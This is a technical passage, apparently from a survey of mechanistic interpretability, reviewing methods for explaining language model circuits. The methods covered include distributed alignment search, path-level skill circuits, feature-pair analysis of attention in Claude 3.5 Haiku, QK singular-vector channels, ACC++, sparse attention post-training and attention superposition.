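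The table gives some of Arad and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each number is the interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. "Raw neurons" here means the coordinates of the activation, and a learned mask selects which ones to swap.

| What the method swaps | Answer's place in the list | Answer token | A city's continent | Carrying the one in addition |
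|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learned subspace (DAS) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected raw neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| The whole activation | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

On average, sparse autoencoder features did worse than raw neurons for every variable and model with results for both. In Gemma-2-2B's best layers, features were ahead on three variables, but only by one point. Reconstruction errors may explain part of the gap, or each variable may be spread over many features. The comparison covers only variables someone already had in mind, whereas researchers can also use features to find variables nobody had thought of.

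DAS's 100% for the answer token doesn't show an advantage over copying the whole activation, which also reaches 100% in the best layer, presumably because it copies the source prompt's answer along with everything else. The answer's place in the list is a harder test, and DAS does clearly better on it.

One team extended DAS with nonlinear functions during training and raised the average score for a city's continent from 75 to 84, but a simpler version of the team's method scored 53 on carrying, slightly below ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough function can learn to compute a variable that the model doesn't have. Nobody submitted results for IOI in this track.

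### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that even a linear subspace can give the predicted output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an input $x$ produces an activation with coordinates $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The model gets its answer from the third coordinate, because the output doesn't depend on the first and the second is always zero.

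If we swap only the direction halfway between the first two coordinates, from a source run with $x = 5$ into a base run with $x = 1$, the base activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output changes from 1 to 5, matching the source's output. The swap gets a perfect score without changing the third coordinate, the one the model uses. It works because the first coordinate varies with the input and the second can affect the output, so swapping a direction that combines them lets the unused signal in the first change the output through the second. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report cases in IOI and factual recall.

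Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that some intuitively correct explanations would also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces. On this view, a direction isn't wrong just because part of it has no effect by itself, since a model can spread a variable over several coordinates, and DAS allows for that.

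The reply weakens the definition, but the toy example still shows that a high score isn't enough. In that example, swapping either of the first two coordinates alone does nothing, and the combined swap produces an activation that never occurs naturally. Both are reasons to look more closely. A coarse subgraph can also help researchers judge a finer result, by showing where the information should be. Makelov and colleagues found a convincing subspace for IOI at a place already identified by earlier work on the circuit.

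### From edges to ordered steps

Knowing what each edge carries doesn't show that the edges form a sequence. Mueller (2024) illustrates this in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with a standard example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it.

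Similarly, if node A affects B and B affects C, A may have no overall effect on C. A is guaranteed to affect C if A can produce every value of B and every path from A to C goes through B. All paths go through the residual stream as a whole, but they usually don't all go through a single head or feature.

Methods that keep only what affects the answer can therefore lose the early steps. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but their circuit contained nothing leading to it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the output to explain. He found earlier features for single numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. But explaining every feature this way would make the graph far too large. Mueller's graph also included features for citations, which may only reflect the texts in the dataset.

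Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, look for whole chains instead. They criticise "atomic ablation", by which they mean removing nodes or edges separately, because it ignores how connected components depend on each other. A circuit for one task may also contain parts that serve other skills. Their method has three steps:

1. Split each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 components whose outputs add up exactly to the layer's output.
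2. Use ACDC to find circuits for small batches of prompts, and for altered versions of those prompts that lack the skill or keep only the last token.
3. Keep the paths that often appear in circuits for the original prompts but not in those for the altered ones.

The first step needs a correction, because an MLP layer's response to two inputs together differs from the sum of its responses to each:

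$$\text{mlp}(a + x) = \text{mlp}(a) + \text{mlp}(x) + \text{compensation}$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $x$ from the residual stream. In the toy AND gate, the response to both inputs is 1 and the response to each alone is 0, so the compensation is 1. The whole interaction is then in a term that belongs to neither path. *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, says that pruning always leaves these terms in place. The split is exact, but the paths may leave out what the components do together.

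Chen, Yang and colleagues compared the paths for copying information from the previous token, for induction, and for in-context learning, which means following a pattern set by examples in the prompt. Apart from the final layer, the main previous-token components were in the first few layers, induction extended to the middle, and in-context learning covered nearly the whole model. The skills also overlapped much more than the ACDC circuits did:

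| Skills compared | Overlap of ACDC circuits | Overlap of skill paths |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and previous token | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| In-context learning and induction | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Greater-Than and induction | 0.05 | 0.13 |

They take this as evidence that complex skills contain simpler ones. But they define the first overlap as the share of induction's edges that also belong to the previous-token skill. To show that induction contains the previous-token skill, they would need the share of the previous-token skill's edges that also belong to induction.

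Removing any one skill's paths lowered accuracy on every skill to between 0 and 8%, compared with 18 to 30% after removing 500 random paths. The paths clearly matter, but this test doesn't show that each set is specific to one skill. The method also counts how often all of a path's edges survive pruning, which doesn't measure how much information passes along the whole path. An edge from A to B and another from B to C could survive for unrelated reasons, even if no information from A reaches C through B.

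An entry in the 2025 shared task tests paths more directly by removing the effect of a whole path from input to output. Arad and colleagues report that the entry's subgraphs for IOI closely matched GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the CMD was 0.57, not much better than the CMD of a random ranking.

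## Why attention moves information between tokens

Even if we know that an edge carries a name or a deadline, we may not know why the information came from one token rather than another. In the IOI task, the name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so the answer depends on where they attend.

A head's QK part determines where it reads, and its OV part determines what it copies. At token $d$, the head computes a score for each token $s$ up to and including $d$, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up what it copies:

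$$e_{ds} = x_d^\top W_{QK}\, x_s \qquad \alpha_{ds} = \frac{\exp(e_{ds})}{\sum_{j \le d} \exp(e_{dj})} \qquad \text{output}_d = \sum_{s \le d} \alpha_{ds}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream vectors at the two tokens. The QK matrix combines the head's query and key weights, and the OV matrix combines its value and output weights.

### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph treats every attention weight $\alpha_{ds}$ as a fixed number. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, this removes the softmax nonlinearity, but also every path by which a feature can change the weights.

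Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered B. The graph showed edges to the answer from the "B" token and from a feature on the tokens after it, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found three "correct answer" features by other means, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

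A toy attention head shows why such a feature can have no edge. Suppose the head copies the letter of each option with strength 1, and a "correct answer" feature adds 3 to the attention score of option B, so the three options have scores of 0, 3 and 0. The attention weights are then 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, and the "B" feature has an edge of 0.91 to the logit for B. If the OV part copies nothing from the "correct answer" feature, that feature's edge is zero. Removing it from the frozen graph changes nothing, but removing it from the real head would make all three weights 1/3, and the model would no longer favor B.

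The graph also adds up the contributions of all heads, so an edge doesn't show which heads carried the information. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where the missing information about attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

### Expanding the score into pairs of features

The score has a simple form that makes it possible to fill this gap. It is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in $x_d$ when $x_s$ is fixed, and the reverse. If each vector is a sum of feature directions $f_i$, with activations $a_i$ at the reading token and $b_j$ at the token it reads from, then

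$$e_{ds} = \Big(\sum_i a_i f_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j b_j f_j\Big) = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \big(f_i^\top W_{QK}\, f_j\big)$$

Each term corresponds to one query feature and one key feature. In practice, the bias and the reconstruction error at each token also add terms.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this expansion to Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". At the final "Mary", some heads attend to "Sue" because of two separate matches. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work. Activations are in parentheses, and each cell is the product of the two activations and the strength of their interaction.

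| | Key: "token after Mary" (1) | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: "Mary" (2)** | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × −0.1 = −0.4 |
| **Query: "name of aunt or uncle" (1)** | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

The score for "Sue" is 3 − 0.4 + 0 + 2 = 4.6. Kamath and colleagues also found that the two matches contributed strongly while the cross terms did not.

The attention "Sue" receives depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own score of 4.6, because the softmax compares them. If two other tokens each score 2, "Sue" gets 87% of the attention. If one of them scores 8 instead, "Sue" gets 3%, although its own feature pairs haven't changed. A term that adds the same amount to every token's score has no effect, however large it is. To explain why a head attended to one token, researchers may therefore have to explain why it didn't attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues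 could inspect the scores for every token, including negative terms, but had no automatic way to find the important ones.

The number of terms is also a problem, because with 100 active features at each token, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two tokens. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) tries to make the pairs easier to read by turning them into rules. A rule might be that a token *a* followed later by a token *b* raises or lowers the likelihood of a certain output feature.

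### What the pairs showed in Haiku

Feature pairs explain a head's attention, but researchers also need to know which heads matter for an edge. Kamath and colleagues call a head's contribution to an edge its head loading:

$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\, \alpha^{h}_{ts}\, \big(f_t^\top W^{h}_{OV}\, f_s\big)$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the source and target features and $\alpha^{h}_{ts}$ is the head's attention from the target's token to the source's.

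This is hard to calculate for transcoder graphs because information can pass through several heads on its way from one feature to another. In GPT-2 small, for example, a signal crossing five layers can go through one of twelve heads or skip attention at each layer. That gives $13^5$, or about 371,000, possible paths, before counting the different tokens it could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. However, effects through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, so the edges may hold only for the prompt being studied.

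On the World War II question, the heads that carried "B" generally tended to attend to "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on the tokens of option B and adding them to the tokens of A or C changed the model's answer, which is good evidence for the final step. But error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so the graph didn't fully explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

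Another prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The heads that copied "Sally" attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to change about 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

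Kamath and colleagues asked a model whether a banana is yellow. They found "concordance heads" that attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and "discordance heads" that did so when they didn't match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries flipped the answer from yes to no. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence of this. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

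In a frozen graph, the banana features would seem to cause "plausible" in one case and "discordant" in the other for no visible reason. The two cases differ in which heads carry those features. These are selected examples from one model, so they don't show how often the method works, and a head may also do something else on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for investigating individual heads, modelled on tools that show how features behave across a dataset.

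### Channels between heads

Another approach looks for the directions through which heads communicate in the model's own weights, without training a dictionary of features. Singular value decomposition writes a head's QK matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top \qquad e_{ds} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

Each term compares one direction at the reading token with one direction at the token it reads from. A head in GPT-2 small has only 64 of these terms, although the residual stream has 768 dimensions. If an earlier head writes mainly along one of these directions, the two heads share a low-rank channel.

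Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such channels in GPT-2 small. They used an existing measure of how much of one matrix's output the next matrix reads:

$$\text{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\|W_1 W_2\|}{\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For whole heads the scores were mostly noise, and heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random ones. Splitting the earlier head into its 64 terms made the pattern much clearer. One term of S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average with name mover 9.9.

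Removing a single high-scoring term generally weakened the name mover's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%, but had little effect for head 7.3. Setting a head's output to different points along its channel made the name mover avoid either the first name or the second, regardless of the prompt.

The same channels helped to explain failures on longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and asked for the missing one. Setting three channel terms to suitable values raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model managed with four. The researchers used the position of the right answer to choose the values, so the result shows that the channels can control which object the model retrieves, not that the model got better at finding the right one.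 This control had a limit. At around nine or ten objects, the regions of values for different positions became small and fragmented.

Merullo and colleagues started from a circuit that others had already mapped. They didn't find a low-rank channel from the previous-token heads into the keys of the induction heads. They also couldn't apply the query and key scores to models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position. Many newer models use these embeddings.

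### Tracing a decision to attend

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) removed the need for a known circuit. When a head attends to a particular token, Franco and Crovella look for the fewest earlier components and the fewest directions such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components hadn't written along those directions.

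The softmax makes attention hard to divide among the components, so the method replaces it with "relative attention", the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. This is linear in the scores, so it can be divided among the components. But tokens with the same relative attention can get very different amounts of attention. If a token has a score of 4 and the two other tokens each have −2, its relative attention is 6 and it gets more than 99% of the attention. If the others have 5 and −9, its relative attention is still 6, but it gets only 27%.

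Even so, Franco and Crovella consistently found small sets of directions, and changing what the components wrote along those directions affected the model's performance. They could trace a circuit from one forward pass, without a corrupted prompt. They also found signals responsible for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention without contributing much information.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improved the method by using the softmax itself. Their version, ACC++, works as follows:

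1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends.
2. Split the residual stream at one of the tokens into the outputs of earlier components.
3. Split each output again along the singular directions, so that every candidate signal is one component writing in one direction.
4. Rank the candidates with integrated gradients on the actual attention weight, then remove them in order until the weight falls below a threshold.

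The removed signals become edges, and the procedure repeats for the heads that wrote them. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, the average graph had 87 nodes and 215 edges, down from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges with the older method. The reduction was smaller in Pythia-160M, from 123 nodes to 76. ACC++ also handles rotary embeddings by applying the rotation to the token vectors before the decomposition.

Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from examples, then tested whether the description distinguished those examples from random text. The descriptions did so reliably for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. Passing this test only shows that a description is better than chance, so it may still be quite inaccurate.

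A subgraph of whole heads could look the same for two prompts that the model handles differently, but the signals between heads would show the difference. In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 is part of the circuit whether the indirect object comes first or second, but it receives different signals in each case. When "Kelly" is the second name, four heads mark it as the second item in a pair, whereas when the indirect object comes first, the signals are less specific and relate to parallel or repeated structure.

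ACC++ depends on a threshold that researchers set with a rule of thumb. Its edges explain only where heads attend, so it would work best alongside a method that follows what they copy. In the Qwen3-4B study, researchers could use it to find which components make heads in layer 24 attend to the deadline, without training a new dictionary. But if the signal came from an MLP layer, the trace would stop there, because ACC++ doesn't identify what caused the layer to write it.

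The singular directions may also be the wrong units. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) finds that singular vectors can match features, but points out that the vectors are perpendicular to each other. Several can match features at once only if those features are nearly perpendicular too. Three features spaced evenly around a circle, as in the earlier example of superposition, can't each have their own singular vector.

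### Making attention sparse

Researchers can change a model so that each head reads from fewer tokens, instead of trying to explain dense attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate to every connection between two tokens in a trained model. Each gate is either open or closed, and the probability that it opens depends on the match between the query and the key. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss below a target.

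| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. A rise of 0.02 or 0.04 in loss means the model assigns, on average, about 2% or 4% less probability to the right next token. That drop is small, though the paper's abstract suggests there is none. The sparse OLMo largely kept its performance on several benchmarks. But the training sequences were short (64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo), so the drop could be different on long documents.

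Draye and colleagues needed 9 heads in the sparse model to explain 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task, compared with 61 in the original. On other tasks, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

Sparse attention also makes feature graphs easier to explain. In graphs from ten prompts, accounting for 90% of an average edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs within heads. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the effect from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Because closed gates contribute exactly zero, the calculation took minutes per graph instead of hours.

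The gates also remove some of the competition between tokens, since whether a gate opens depends only on its own query and key. Some competition remains because the weight on an open connection still comes from a softmax over all the tokens.

The main objection is that these circuits belong to the retrained model. Even if its loss is similar, the original model may not have used the same heads in the same way, and training with a penalty on connections can change how heads are used. The method is therefore more useful to a developer who can deploy the sparse model than to someone who needs to explain an existing one.

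The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues have the same drawback, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that their training is unstable.

### Replacing the attention layer

A third option leaves the model unchanged and trains a substitute for its attention layers, much as transcoders substitute for MLP layers. The substitute makes some errors, but the model doesn't lose any ability.

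In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues first tried to imitate an attention layer with a wider one made of many simple heads. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the researchers couldn't resolve the problems with training. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) also replaces attention layers.

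Jermyn and colleagues had more success with multitoken transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads from one token, moves its activation using a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes to another token. Many features had clear roles, such as attending to surprising items in a list. But because the transcoder reuses the model's attention patterns, it can't be used to explain how they form. When Kamath and colleagues tried this approach in their graphs, errors also built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

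Jermyn and colleagues began work on "QK diagonalization" to explain attention patterns. This method trains separate query and key features and lets each query feature interact with only one key feature, so a hundred features on each side would give 100 terms instead of 10,000.

### One feature spread over several heads

Any method that explains one head at a time could fail if the model's real units of attention are spread over several heads, which is known as attention superposition. Suppose one head divides its attention equally between a name and a place and copies a signal from each with strength 1. Another head divides its attention equally between the same place and a token with nothing to copy, and copies the signal with strength −1. Together, they copy 0.5 from the name and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from the place, even though neither head's QK part contains a rule for attending only to names.

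Jermyn and colleagues found evidence that features are spread across attention heads in an 18-layer model. When they restricted each multitoken feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. Features also seem to be spread across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on attention values from layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. They presented these results as preliminary.

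If attention features are spread out in this way, researchers would need to find a group of heads first and then explain the group's combined attention. Adding up the heads' scores wouldn't be enough, because each head applies its own softmax before the outputs are added.

Kamath and colleagues also left the effect of position on attention for future work. Position could matter if, for example, a prompt mentions two aunts, since the model might need to copy the name of the more recent one.
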